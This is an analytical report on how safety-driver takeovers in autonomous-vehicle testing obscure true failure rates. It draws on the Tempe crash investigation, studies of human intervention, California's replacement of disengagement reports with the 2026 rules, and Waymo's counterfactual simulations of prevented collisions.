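| 1.0 | 97.7% | 159 | 168 | 0.23 |
| 1.5 | 93.3% | 67 | 76 | 0.67 |
| 2.0 | 84.1% | 23 | 31 | 1.6 |
| 2.5 | 69.1% | 6 | 13 | 3.1 |

The car is the same in every row. Raising the threshold from 1 to 2 cuts takeovers by more than 80 percent but increases crashes sevenfold. Someone who looked only at the takeover rate could easily mistake the drop for better software. The crash count might not correct the mistake, because with 1.6 crashes expected per million miles, about one fleet in five would finish its million miles without any. The bell curves are only a convenience, but the direction of the effect does not depend on them.

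A takeover also has to come early enough to prevent the crash, so operators must act before they can be sure it is needed. The NTSB calculated that an operator in the Tempe crash could have stopped short of the pedestrian by braking as hard as possible about two seconds before impact. The software did not recognise the emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so an operator who waited to see whether the car would react would have braked too late. A careful operator on that road therefore has to take over while the software still has time to correct itself, and even a well-judged takeover leaves it unknown whether the software would have done so.

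### Two fleets with the same record

Two imaginary fleets show how much this can hide. The figures are per million miles, and every underlying failure would cause a crash if nobody intervened.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying failures | 10 | 5 |
| Share caught by operators | 95% | 90% |
| Failures caught | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Needless takeovers | 90 | 95 |
| Recorded takeovers | 99.5 | 99.5 |
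| Recorded crashes | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both fleets report 99.5 takeovers and 0.5 crashes, although A's cars fail twice as often. As with the two laboratories, more testing would not reveal the difference. If both companies removed their operators, A would have 10 crashes per million miles and B would have 5.

Fleet B's operators miss a larger share of failures than fleet A's and also take over needlessly more often. If both fleets meet the same number of harmless scares, a different threshold for taking over can't explain this, because moving a threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. B's operators must then be worse at telling danger from harmless oddities. B also has the better cars, and there are reasons to expect better cars to have worse supervisors.

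### Why better machines can have worse supervisors

Zhao and colleagues argue that better driving software probably makes drivers less able to intervene when they need to. Drivers who rarely have to act may lose track of what is happening around the car and so fail to notice danger. They may also trust the car more, so that when they do see danger, they assume the car will deal with it. In the detector model, losing track lowers the operator's sensitivity, and trust raises the threshold for taking over.

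The operator in Tempe had completed the test route 73 times with the software in control. On the night of the crash, she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds. It happened about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit the pedestrian, and nothing went wrong on that lap.

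About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned the safety driver that it was disengaging, and she took manual control three seconds later. It didn't alert her to the pedestrian until about 0.2 seconds before impact, so she had to notice the danger herself. That is a different task from answering a warning, and people do it badly over long periods.

The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", meaning the tendency to monitor an automated system less closely than it requires. It cites research in which people detected failures less well when failures were rare. Complacency may not be the explanation, since she might have broken a rule against using phones in any job. However, she was not the only operator to do so, as Uber had caught 18 breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Managers usually checked the videos only after someone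 reported a problem, so we can't infer much from this number about how common the habit was.

Operator complacency can cancel or even outweigh the benefit of better software in a supervised test. If a company halves its failures from 10 to 5 per million miles while the share its operators catch falls from 95 to 90 percent, crashes stay at 0.5 per million miles. If the share falls to 80 percent, crashes double to 1.

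Staffing also affects when operators take over. Uber at first put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to note events on a laptop. It dropped the second person in September and October 2017, after installing a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. According to the NTSB, the second person could spot hazards and served as a reminder of the driver's duties, and without one the driver sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it restored the second person and added a camera system that alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds. Its test record therefore covers three kinds of supervision.

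### Expectations, stakes and effort

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, propose a formula for when a person takes over from a robot:

P(takeover) = Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of what the person would do in situation s, and E[Q(s, a′)] is the value of what the person expects the robot to do. The difference between them represents perceived danger. The constant c is the effort of intervening and acts as the threshold, and Φ, the cumulative normal curve, turns the result into a probability. Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a countertop. A person is more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, even if the robot moves the same way, because a mistake would do more damage.

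Operators' expectations depend partly on trust. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) summarises earlier analyses of California's disengagement reports, including one that linked low trust to quicker manual takeovers. Another, covering data up to 2020, found that test drivers had initiated 80 percent of disengagements, either as a precaution or because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable. They may have taken over so often because they trusted the cars too little, or because they saw real faults that the software missed.

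Training also changes what operators expect. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks and included practice on a closed track, where motorised dummies stepped out like jaywalkers. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers during testing, but the software could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. An operator who knew this would have reason to take over whenever someone stood near the edge of the road, while one who knew only that the car usually coped might wait. After the crash, Uber added more training on the system's limitations. Such training should prevent crashes, but it can also raise the takeover rate even if the software stays the same.

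Knowing what the machine intends to do also helps the operator decide when to take over. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) describes a study at the remote-driving company Vay, where trainees drove cars from an operations centre and announced their intentions aloud to a safety driver in the car. Among trainees with less than 200 km of experience, 27 interventions followed late braking for a stop sign or traffic light. In 25 of them, the trainee had already called out the sign or light but did not brake adequately. Because the safety drivers knew the trainee had seen it, they could concentrate on the braking. Automated cars seldom give operators such clear information. In Tempe, the software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian, but the operator had no indication of this.

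Operators will probably take over sooner at higher speeds and in heavier traffic because a failure could do more harm, and higher speed also leaves less time to wait. One study that Ward summarises found disengagements less likely on streets than on freeways, which fits this explanation, though freeways may also have exposed different software faults. With passengers aboard, an operator may take over early to spare them a rough ride, or hesitate because a takeover looks like a failed demonstration. Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017, so its takeover rates before and after that month may not be comparable.

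Employers can change how much effort a takeover takes. Uber told operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake, which makes a takeover quick and easy. Instructions also affect how reluctant drivers are to take over. Drivers who must justify each takeover to a supervisor might hold back, while those told to disengage at any doubt have no reason to. Protocols for robot trainers similarly set the threshold for intervening.

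A tired operator probably notices less and reacts more slowly, and so would take over less often and catch a smaller share of failures. The last hours of a shift could then look smoother than the first. The NTSB ruled out fatigue in the Tempe crash, where the operator had been at the wheel for about 45 minutes. Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving at the time, with breaks, but later limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift.

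### What studies of supervisors have found

Hans and Adamy followed 25 trainee remote drivers at Vay in Las Vegas from August 2023 to December 2024. The trainees covered 14,292 km, and the analysis includes 183 interventions by safety drivers, or about one every 78 km. The intervention rate fell steeply over a trainee's first 400 km and then levelled off. Safety drivers intervened for late braking for signs at 6 mph or more once every 165 km among trainees with less than 200 km of experience, and once every 1,270 km among those with more.

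Hans and Adamy attribute the decline to learning. Learning probably explains most of it, since running a stop sign is a plain mistake, but safety drivers may also have come to trust the trainees and waited longer to intervene. The group with data also shrank, from 25 trainees in the first 200 km to 16 beyond 500 km. If the weaker trainees dropped out, the average would have improved even if nobody learned anything. The study does not compare the safety drivers with one another, so it can't show how much of the decline came from changes in their behavior.

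The safety drivers at Vay were supervising a person watching screens, so the rates do not carry over to software. The study kept only interventions in which the safety driver had responded appropriately, such as to a trainee's error, which removes the most obvious false alarms. A reviewer can often recognise a mistake on video, but Hans and Adamy still could not say whether the errors would have led to danger if no one had intervened.

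Robot arms allow closer study because researchers can record every movement and compare it with a good solution. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers trained a reference controller for each task and used it to score how close the arm was to success at any moment.

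People took over after the robot arm had stopped making progress or had slipped back, and this held for every participant and task. The arm's current action was about as good when they took over as when they did not, although some earlier models assumed that people react to individual bad actions. The model built from these results makes the chance of a takeover depend on whether progress over the last several steps has fallen below a set level.

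On held-out data, the progress model predicted 61 percent of takeovers, compared with 45 percent for a model based on the quality of the current action and 8 percent for random guessing at the human rate. Stalled progress clearly matters, but only 17.5 percent of the progress model's predictions were correct, so a stall alone does not reliably indicate when an operator will take over.

The result may also reflect the researchers' instructions. They first introduced participants to an intervention protocol, and they report that participants stepped in when the robot was unsuccessful or made too little progress. If the protocol told people to watch for stalls, the study partly measured how well they followed it. Nothing in the simulation could break or hurt anyone, so participants could let a gripper fumble with a can for longer than a safety driver could let a car drift toward a cyclist.

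If operators do react mainly to stalls, the log will contain most of the sudden failures and few of the slow ones, because operators have plenty of time to step in when a robot gets stuck but not when it suddenly drops a glass. The log would then misrepresent how the robot fails as well as how often.

A takeover is also poor evidence that the robot was about to do something worse than the person did. The person's action was better than the robot's, by the reference controller's scoring, in only 52 to 70 percent of corrections, depending on the participant. About 30 percent of the stretches under human control left the arm further from its goal.

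Assumptions about operators can change which learning method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise training with six learning methods and ranked the methods by final success. Simulated supervisors that reacted to stalled progress produced the same ranking, but those that reacted to bad actions or intervened at random produced different ones.

Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their formula on ten people aged 20 to 28 who supervised a real robot arm as it tried to fit an octagonal block through a matching hole. The participants first watched three attempts to learn what the robot could do, and were not told how often to intervene. Their intervention rate stayed around 30 to 40 percent. The formula predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than always guessing that no one would intervene, which is right 60 to 70 percent of the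 time.

The formula uses only the current situation, but Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may wait for a robot to fail in a recoverable way before they take control. The stalls in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study also suggest this, but that study tested a different action-based model, so its results do not directly refute this one. The formula also assumes that people know accurately what the robot will do. That assumption is weakest just after a software update, when an operator's experience is with the previous version.

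The three studies show some of what prompts people to take over, but they can't show how much people's thresholds differ, because only one supervisor watched each event.

### Measuring the threshold

The most direct way to compare operators is to show many of them the same videos and record when each would take over. If the researchers know how each event would end without a takeover, they can calculate each operator's hits and false alarms. They usually won't know this for clips that end in a real takeover, so they need events that ran to their end or that a simulator can continue.

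Video can also show less than an operator would see from the car. In the recordings from the Tempe car, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited the site at night found that visibility was considerably better than the video suggested. A police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar clothing when the car was 637 feet from the impact site. The officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver would probably have to be closer to notice a pedestrian. Still, a person judging from the video alone might conclude that hardly anyone could have stopped. People who watch clips for a test are also more alert than operators on their 73rd lap, so the method measures when an attentive operator would take over but provides little information about how often attention lapses.

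Repeating a physical scenario on a closed track gives operators the real view and the real controls. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the Tempe crash with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle to test Volvo's automatic braking. A company could use a similar set-up with software that fails to brake, and measure how close each operator lets the car get to the dummy. Operators learn quickly, however, so each operator's first run is the most informative. They also expect trouble on a track, so they probably take over sooner than they would on the road.

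Injected faults better address the problem of operators expecting a failure. The company makes the software misbehave at random moments during ordinary work, without warning the operator, and counts how many faults the operator catches. The fraction caught is an estimate of h, which differs between the two fleets. But reliably distinguishing a 95 percent catch rate from a 90 percent one takes more than 400 injected faults per fleet, by the usual statistical standards. The faults must also be mild enough not to endanger anyone, and operators may respond to mild faults differently from serious ones.

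Frequent injected faults also keep operators alert. In Fleet A, an operator who drives 100 miles per shift would meet a real failure about once in 1,000 shifts. Injecting one fault every five shifts would make failures about 200 times as common. People are worse at detecting failures that are rare, so the test would probably overstate how many real failures the operator catches.

A company can also use its existing logs to estimate how much operators differ, by treating operator identity as a random effect. It models the logarithm of the takeover rate as the sum of a machine term and an operator term, with the operator terms drawn from a normal distribution. If their standard deviation were 0.5, an operator one standard deviation above average would take over about 2.7 times as often as one the same distance below. The company doesn't have to stage dangerous situations to do this, and it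 can discover that an apparent improvement in the software came from a change of staff.

The method works only if operators move between machines, software versions and routes. Otherwise the model can't separate the effect of a nervous operator from that of a difficult route. Outsiders can't use it on California's 2023 reports, since none of the nine data fields that Ward lists identifies the operator. The method also compares operators only with one another, so if everyone in a company becomes complacent together, the drop in takeovers will look like an improvement in the machine.

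Even swapping operators between the fleets would be of limited help. Suppose Fleet A's operators drove Fleet B's cars and took over needlessly as often as they did in their own. They would record 94.75 takeovers per million miles, compared with 99.5 in their own cars. The difference is real, but it is so small relative to the number of needless takeovers that confirming it would take nearly 70 million miles in each fleet's cars.

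## What disengagement reports recorded and why California replaced them

For more than a decade, most public evidence about takeovers came from the disengagement reports that companies filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Claims Journal (2020) called them the only standardized measure of self-driving technology available to the American public. The reports did not show how readily each company's operators took over, and companies disagreed about what they were required to report. In April 2026 California replaced the reports with measures that cover more kinds of driving but probably leave out many takeovers in which a driver corrected a dangerous decision by the software.

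### What companies had to report

From 2014, every company with a California testing permit had to report each year how far its cars had driven in autonomous mode, how often that mode had disengaged, and why. The same duty applied to permits for testing without a driver, which the state began to allow in 2018. The legal definition of a disengagement covered only detected failures and takeovers that safety required. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a legislative hearing, a disengagement in a driverless car counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required someone to switch the technology off.

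The reporting requirement excluded a lot of driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) lists private roads, other states, simulation, and driver-assistance systems that need constant supervision. Companies also did not have to report disengagements during commercial service, which requires a deployment permit.

Because the disengagement reports excluded commercial service, they came to omit most of Waymo's driving. According to the Assembly paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies together drove fewer than 25 million test miles in the three reporting years that span this period, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) and the following year's release. Even if Waymo had driven all of those test miles, they would account for less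 than half of its total.

### Google's first report

Google's first report listed 341 disengagements. The technology detected a failure in 272 of them, and the driver took over for safety in the other 69. Google simulated what would have happened in those 69 cases if the driver had done nothing. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Reports Self-Driving Car Mistakes*, Google calculated that the car would probably have avoided contact in 56 of them and would have hit something in the other 13. If the simulations were right, about one driver takeover in five prevented a contact.

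Google acknowledged that some of the other 56 takeovers involved behaviour that could cause contacts in other settings. For example, a car that drifts out of its lane has the same fault on an empty street as it does beside a cyclist, but only the drift beside the cyclist would count as a simulated contact.

The count of 13 contacts also excludes any that might have resulted from the 272 failures that the technology detected. Without further evidence about those failures, the total could be anywhere from 13 to 285. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group and longtime critic of the industry, asked Google to release its videos and technical data, which would have let outsiders check the judgements behind these numbers.

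### Different readings of the same duty

4brad's 2017 blog post *California publishes robocar "intervention" reports* describes how differently companies interpreted the rules. Cruise labelled most of its disengagements "planned", a category the rules did not cover. The post says Cruise left out its unplanned disengagements, which the rules did cover. Delphi gave real causes, and Nissan gave a lot of detail. Some companies did most of their testing on tracks, where they had nothing to report.

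A count of planned disengagements mainly measures how often a company chose to avoid a situation, while a count of unplanned ones measures how often a driver or the system reacted to one, so it makes little sense to add the two together or compare them across companies. The problem persisted in the 2023 reports, for which The Robot Report observed that each company still decided for itself what a disengagement was. The DMV did enforce the filing requirement, and said it was suspending the permit of Pegasus Technology Holdings, which submitted no report.

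IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* counted 2,578 disengagements at nine companies in 2016, none of which led to an accident. Waymo had only 124 of them, although it drove 635,868 miles, over 95 percent of the total. The other eight companies together averaged at least one disengagement every 14 miles. Differences in reporting can hardly explain a gap of several hundredfold between their rate and Waymo's, so the reports did distinguish a mature programme from experimental ones, but they were much less useful for comparing companies at a similar stage.

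### Why miles per disengagement cannot rank companies

Consumer Watchdog compiled these figures from the last disengagement reports, which cover the year to November 2025.

| Company | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |

By this measure, Zoox's cars did three times as well as Waymo's. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Zoox had only 20 disengagements, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement, compared with about 17,000 to 22,000 for Waymo.

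But differences in how the companies tested could easily account for the gap. In the detector model described earlier, raising the takeover threshold by one standard deviation cut takeovers more than fivefold with no change to the car. Zoox's drivers could have been slower to intervene, or Waymo's could have been testing on harder streets. The reports also excluded Waymo's commercial service, so its test miles may have included an unusually large share of new software and unfamiliar places. We can't tell from the entries which explanation is right, and the DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

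The growth of driverless testing made the ratio even harder to interpret. Driverless miles rose from 552,895 (12 percent of all test miles) in the year to November 2024 to 4.192 million (nearly half) the next year. Because a driverless car has nobody in the driver's seat to take over as a precaution, pooling its miles with supervised miles would raise miles per disengagement even if the software stayed the same.

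### The case for dropping the reports

The DMV's draft rules of April 2025 would have expanded disengagement reports. After the industry collectively opposed this, the DMV instead dropped the reports from the rules it finished in 2026.

California DMV's Final Statement of Reasons says the companies argued that disengagements, system failures and immobilised vehicles are similar events in which the system stops driving. Of the three, they considered disengagements the least directly related to safety, because drivers often switch the system off for discretionary or routine reasons. The DMV accepted this and wrote that it no longer considered disengagements "the most meaningful metric" of safety performance.

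The available evidence supports much of this argument. Many takeovers were precautionary, and Google's simulations suggested that most driver takeovers prevented no contact.

The old rule's definition excluded routine deactivations, so the DMV overstates the problem when it says companies had to report "any deactivation", including routine ones. Routine disengagements got into the reports partly because companies interpreted the rule differently, and the DMV could have addressed that with a clearer definition. It could also have kept every driver takeover in the record and added a column for the reason. That would have meant more work for companies, but it would have kept the information analysts need to estimate how many failures the drivers prevented.

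### The 2026 rules

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules on 28 April 2026. Companies now file five kinds of report.

| Report | What it covers | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A test driver takes over in response to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably | Vehicles with a driver |
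| Immobilisations | A car stops in a travel lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it | Driverless vehicles |
| Hard braking | The system brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows the car by at least 3 m/s, on a road with a posted limit of 35 mph or higher | Testing only |
| Mileage | Miles in autonomous mode | Testing and deployment |
| Crashes | The full report that the company sends to federal regulators | Testing and deployment |

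Companies had to start reporting the first four 120 days after the rules took effect, which was 26 August 2026 if the rules took effect on the day they were announced. The crash rule has no such delay. Since July 2026, police officers who see an automated vehicle break a traffic law have also been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to the DMV. These notices carry no specified penalty, according to the Assembly paper.

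In some respects the new record is better. Most of the new reports are monthly, and at least some now cover commercial service. Companies with both kinds of testing permit must separate supervised miles from driverless ones. But the old series has ended, so researchers can't extend the trends they fitted to it. Neither system appears to cover the months between the last disengagement reports and the first new ones.

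Immobilisation reports fill a gap, because the DMV had previously learned of stranded cars only from social media and the news. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved. But many of these stops might not count under the new definition, because a car that blocks a lane for half an hour and then drives away by itself has not needed anyone to retrieve or drive it.

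### When working software makes a bad decision

The main weakness of the new rules is that they no longer cover every takeover needed for safety. The old rules required a company to report any such takeover, whatever the cause. Now a takeover counts only if it responds to what California DMV's adopted text calls a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". The text defines this as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving "on a sustained basis".

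A dead sensor clearly qualifies as a malfunction under the new rules, but it is much less clear whether a bad decision by working software does. In the Tempe crash, no component had broken. The software was running as Uber had written it when it discarded the pedestrian's tracking history. If the operator had braked in time and the test had taken place in California, the old rules would have required a report. The new rules would require one only if a design flaw counts as a malfunction.

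The text partly supports a broad reading. It defines system failures to include situations in which the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", and it lists software issues and the actions of other road users among the causes. But the words "on a sustained basis" fit a lasting fault better than a single misjudgement. The DMV also says it wants data on performance problems, not on "conservative safety practices", a phrase that could cover almost any early takeover. The narrow reading seems more natural, and it requires less reporting.

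A driver who grabs the wheel because the car is drifting toward a cyclist usually doesn't know whether a camera failed or the software misjudged the gap. The company's engineers have to work out the cause afterwards, and the company then decides whether the takeover belongs in its report. Companies had similar discretion under the old rules, which let them judge what safety required, and the change does not remove it.

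A narrow reading would remove a lot of data. Drivers initiated 84 percent of the disengagements reported for 2023, so reporting only those that the system initiated would have cut the total by 84 percent without any change in the cars. The real drop should be smaller, because drivers sometimes notice a malfunction before the system does, and those disengagements would still be reported.

The DMV closed one loophole. According to the 2017 blog post, Google considered a disengagement a real incident only if its simulation ended in contact. Under the new rules, a company must report every system failure that led to a takeover, whatever its simulations predict. Optimistic simulations can no longer remove these failures from the count, but the company still decides which events were system failures.

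### What the braking reports can catch

Braking reports don't depend on anyone finding a malfunction, so they could reveal some bad decisions by working software. The required drop in speed, 3 m/s, is about 7 mph, and 5 m/s² is about half the acceleration of gravity. A car braking at barely more than 5 m/s² loses 2.5 m/s in half a second, so it has to brake for about 0.6 seconds to qualify.

The DMV designed the measure mainly to catch unexpected braking. The Assembly paper cites research finding that 58 percent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. It also mentions a federal investigation of Cruise over hard braking, which ended after a software recall. The DMV restricted the reports to faster roads because unexpected braking is more dangerous there. It set the threshold to exclude harmless manoeuvres because it feared that reporting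 them would mislead the public.

Companies must report what kind of object triggered the braking, if any, how far away it was, and how fast the car was closing on it. This allows a simple check. To lose a closing speed v within a distance d, a car must decelerate at a rate of at least

a = v² / 2d.

If a car is closing at 10 m/s on an object 20 metres away, braking at 2.5 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision, so braking at more than 5 m/s² was probably an overreaction. If the object is 8 metres away, the car needs more than 6 m/s², so the system either reacted late or faced a sudden hazard. This calculation ignores the delay before the brakes act and assumes that the object keeps a constant speed, but it can distinguish many false alarms from near misses. The disengagement reports contained no comparable numbers.

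However, the measure covers only braking by the automated system. It does not count a test driver's braking for a pedestrian the software missed, or a swerve toward a cyclist. Uber's cars could have repeated the unsafe "right hook" turn they made in San Francisco indefinitely without producing a reportable braking event, especially since many city streets have speed limits below 35 mph.

Takeovers censor the braking record too. Suppose a car approaches stopped traffic and would brake hard in two seconds. If a cautious driver takes over first, the car never brakes hard and the company has no event to report, whereas a more patient driver would let the car brake and the company would have to report it. Companies with cautious drivers will therefore tend to report fewer braking events, even if their software is no better.

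This reverses an incentive, because early takeovers by drivers made a company look worse in the old reports but can make it look better in the new ones. The change improves safety during testing, since early takeovers protect people on the road. But it also makes the reports less useful for learning the underlying failure rate, because the failures that drivers prevent may no longer appear in any of the five reports.

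| Event | Old disengagement report | New reports |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor fails and the test driver takes over | Yes | System failure |
| Working software steers toward a cyclist and the test driver takes over in time | Yes | Probably none |
| The system brakes hard for a shadow on a 45 mph road and the driver lets it | No | Hard braking, if the car is on a testing permit |
| The system does the same on a 25 mph street | No | None |
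| A driverless car in commercial service stops in a lane and has to be towed | No | Immobilisation |
| A driverless car drives through a construction zone without hitting anything or braking hard | No | None, unless a police officer issues a notice |

The last row resembles a real case from November 2026. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV barred Waymo's cars from state freeways after several of them drove through construction zones. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard", according to Kelety (2026) in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The new rules allowed targeted restrictions like this one, whereas earlier rules only let the DMV suspend or revoke a permit. But the routine reports are poorly suited to revealing such behaviour, because a car can enter a closed lane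 smoothly with every component working.

### What critics lose, and what the DMV relies on

Critics of the industry had used the disengagement reports despite their flaws. Nuro reported 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in the year to November 2025, or one every 646 miles. Consumer Watchdog said this was not "exactly a vote of confidence" in the robotaxi that Uber, Lucid and Nuro planned to launch in San Francisco. The rate was about 30 times Waymo's. Nuro's drivers may have been unusually cautious, but their caution would have to be extreme to explain the gap by itself. Under the new rules, outsiders could see a similar warning only if Nuro classed the events as system failures or the cars braked hard.

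The rules also allow companies to test and operate heavy driverless trucks. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, reports that the California Teamsters have vowed to challenge the rules in court.

The narrower record matters most when a company asks to remove its safety drivers. An ordinary car must first complete 50,000 supervised test miles, and the application must list the past year's system failures, hard braking events and reported crashes. If a company applies with exactly 50,000 miles and no system failures, the usual rule of thumb gives a 95 percent upper limit of about one failure every 17,000 miles. The application could also omit hundreds of takeovers in which drivers corrected software that had not failed, although the cars would soon have to handle those situations alone. The DMV separately requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably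 safe, and its reviewers could ask about takeovers when they assess it.

### Crashes soon after a takeover

If a takeover fails to prevent a crash, the company usually still has to report it to federal regulators. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes if an automated driving system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if a person was driving by then. California adopted the June 2025 version of the order, and its requirements will continue to apply in the state even if the federal government withdraws it.

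Because of the window, a company must report a crash even if the system switched off just before impact. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds after its automated driving system shut down. The software had wrongly treated a tiny rounding discrepancy as a sign that the car was in the wrong place. A rule that covered only crashes with the system still engaged would have excluded this one, even though the shutdown caused it.

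Because of the 30-second window, companies also report crashes that the software may not have caused. Waymo had to report the October 2023 crash in San Francisco in which the test driver took over, accelerated into a turn and collided with a cyclist. Anyone who attributes every crash in the federal data to the automated system would blame the software for the driver's manoeuvre. An analyst has to read each crash's description to judge who or what caused it.

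Some crashes fall outside the window even though a takeover contributed to them. A driver might take over when the automated system can't handle a situation, stop on the shoulder, and be hit by a truck a minute later. A longer window would include more of these crashes, but also more that had nothing to do with the automated system.

The most important omission is the successful takeover, which leaves no crash to report at any window length.

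California requires test cars to store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. The DMV can also request up to 30 seconds of data about a system failure, including the car's speed, its steering and braking commands, and camera footage showing what it was tracking. An engineer would need much the same data to simulate what would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over, but the DMV has no routine way to request it for a takeover that the company never reported.

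## Simulating what would have happened without the takeover

A company that keeps the sensor data from a takeover can use it to simulate what would have happened if the software had kept driving. Engineers call this counterfactual simulation. It is the most direct way to estimate q, the share of interventions that would have ended in failure, because it produces a separate result for each takeover. But each result depends on a model of how the car and everyone near it would have behaved without the takeover.

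### Waymo's procedure

Schwall and colleagues described the five-step method in 2020 and applied it to the 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with trained operators around Phoenix in 2019.

1. Engineers load the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration from just before the operator took over, along with what its sensors recorded.
2. They run the driving software from that point to find the path the car would have taken.
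3. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.
4. If it does, and the other person would probably have reacted, they replace that person's recorded path with a model of how people try to avoid collisions.
5. If the two still touch, they estimate the severity from what the car hit, the speed and the angle.

Waymo ran the software version that was in the car at the time. Its engineers had already used the 2019 disengagements to improve later versions, so testing those versions on the same events would have overstated their performance. The results therefore describe the 2019 software and provide little information about Waymo's cars today.

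Schwall and colleagues explain the fourth step with a hypothetical case. A Waymo car detects a pedestrian on the sidewalk near a crosswalk and starts to slow down, with another car behind it. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed. In the simulation, the software slows the car down a lot before continuing. The following car had no reason to slow down in the recording, so its recorded path may run through the back of the simulated Waymo car. A real driver would probably have braked, so Waymo discards the recorded path and simulates a driver who brakes or swerves after a certain response time.

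Waymo calibrated these models on recordings of real collisions and near-collisions. It uses different models for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists, and for different situations, such as a car braking ahead or someone emerging from behind an obstacle.

Waymo uses the models only when the replay shows an overlap, so they can remove a contact but can't add one. Suppose an operator brakes and a cyclist stops in response. The cyclist also stops in the replay, but might have kept going if the car had. If the simulated car misses the stopped cyclist, Waymo counts no contact and doesn't simulate what would have happened if the cyclist had kept going.

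### What the simulations added to the record

Waymo's cars were in 20 actual contacts, and simulation predicted contact in another 27 cases if the operator had not taken over. In two of the 20, the operator took over before the contact, and simulation predicted a somewhat worse outcome without the takeover. Waymo counted these two as simulated, which gives 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

Waymo graded severity using the classes in ISO 26262, a safety standard for vehicle electronics, which range from S0 (no injury expected) to S3 (possible critical injuries). An event reaches S1 when it has at least a 10 percent chance of causing a minor injury or worse. Waymo also split S1 events by whether an airbag in any of the vehicles deployed or would have deployed.

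| Severity | Actual contacts | Simulated contacts | Share that actually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 14 | 16 | 47% |
| S1, no airbag | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| S1, airbag | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| S2 or S3 | 0 | 0 | – |

If the simulations were right, the actual record understated S0 contacts by a factor of about 2, S1 contacts without airbag deployment by 9, and airbag-level events by 2.7. One of the three actual airbag-level events happened in a driverless car, so no operator could have prevented it. Excluding that event, the factor for supervised driving is 3.5. Supervised driving had one actual airbag-level event about every 3 million miles, or one every 870,000 miles counting the simulated events as well.

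These factors are rough. With 2 actual events out of 7, the long-run share of events that get past the operator could be anywhere from 4 to 71 percent. The factors also depend on the two reclassified contacts, which did happen but were less severe than in simulation. If both were S1 contacts without an airbag, the actual record would contain 3 contacts in that class, and the factor would be closer to 3 than to 9. The zeros for S2 and S3 are weak evidence too. Schwall and colleagues consider 6.1 million miles too few to draw conclusions about severe crashes, and a count of zero is compatible with a true rate of one every 2 million miles.

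The simulations changed the picture of how the cars collided even more than the picture of how often.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning vehicles | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe, same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist strikes the car | 1 | 2 |
| A vehicle reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |

In all 14 actual rear-end collisions, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind. An operator waiting at a red light can do little to prevent that, but can brake when someone pulls out of a driveway. Rear-end collisions made up 78 percent of actual contacts but only 34 percent of actual and simulated contacts combined. An engineer who looked only at actual contacts could easily have missed the more dangerous problem of crossing and turning collisions, which made up 6 percent of actual contacts but 32 percent of the combined total,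 including five of the eight severe enough to deploy airbags.

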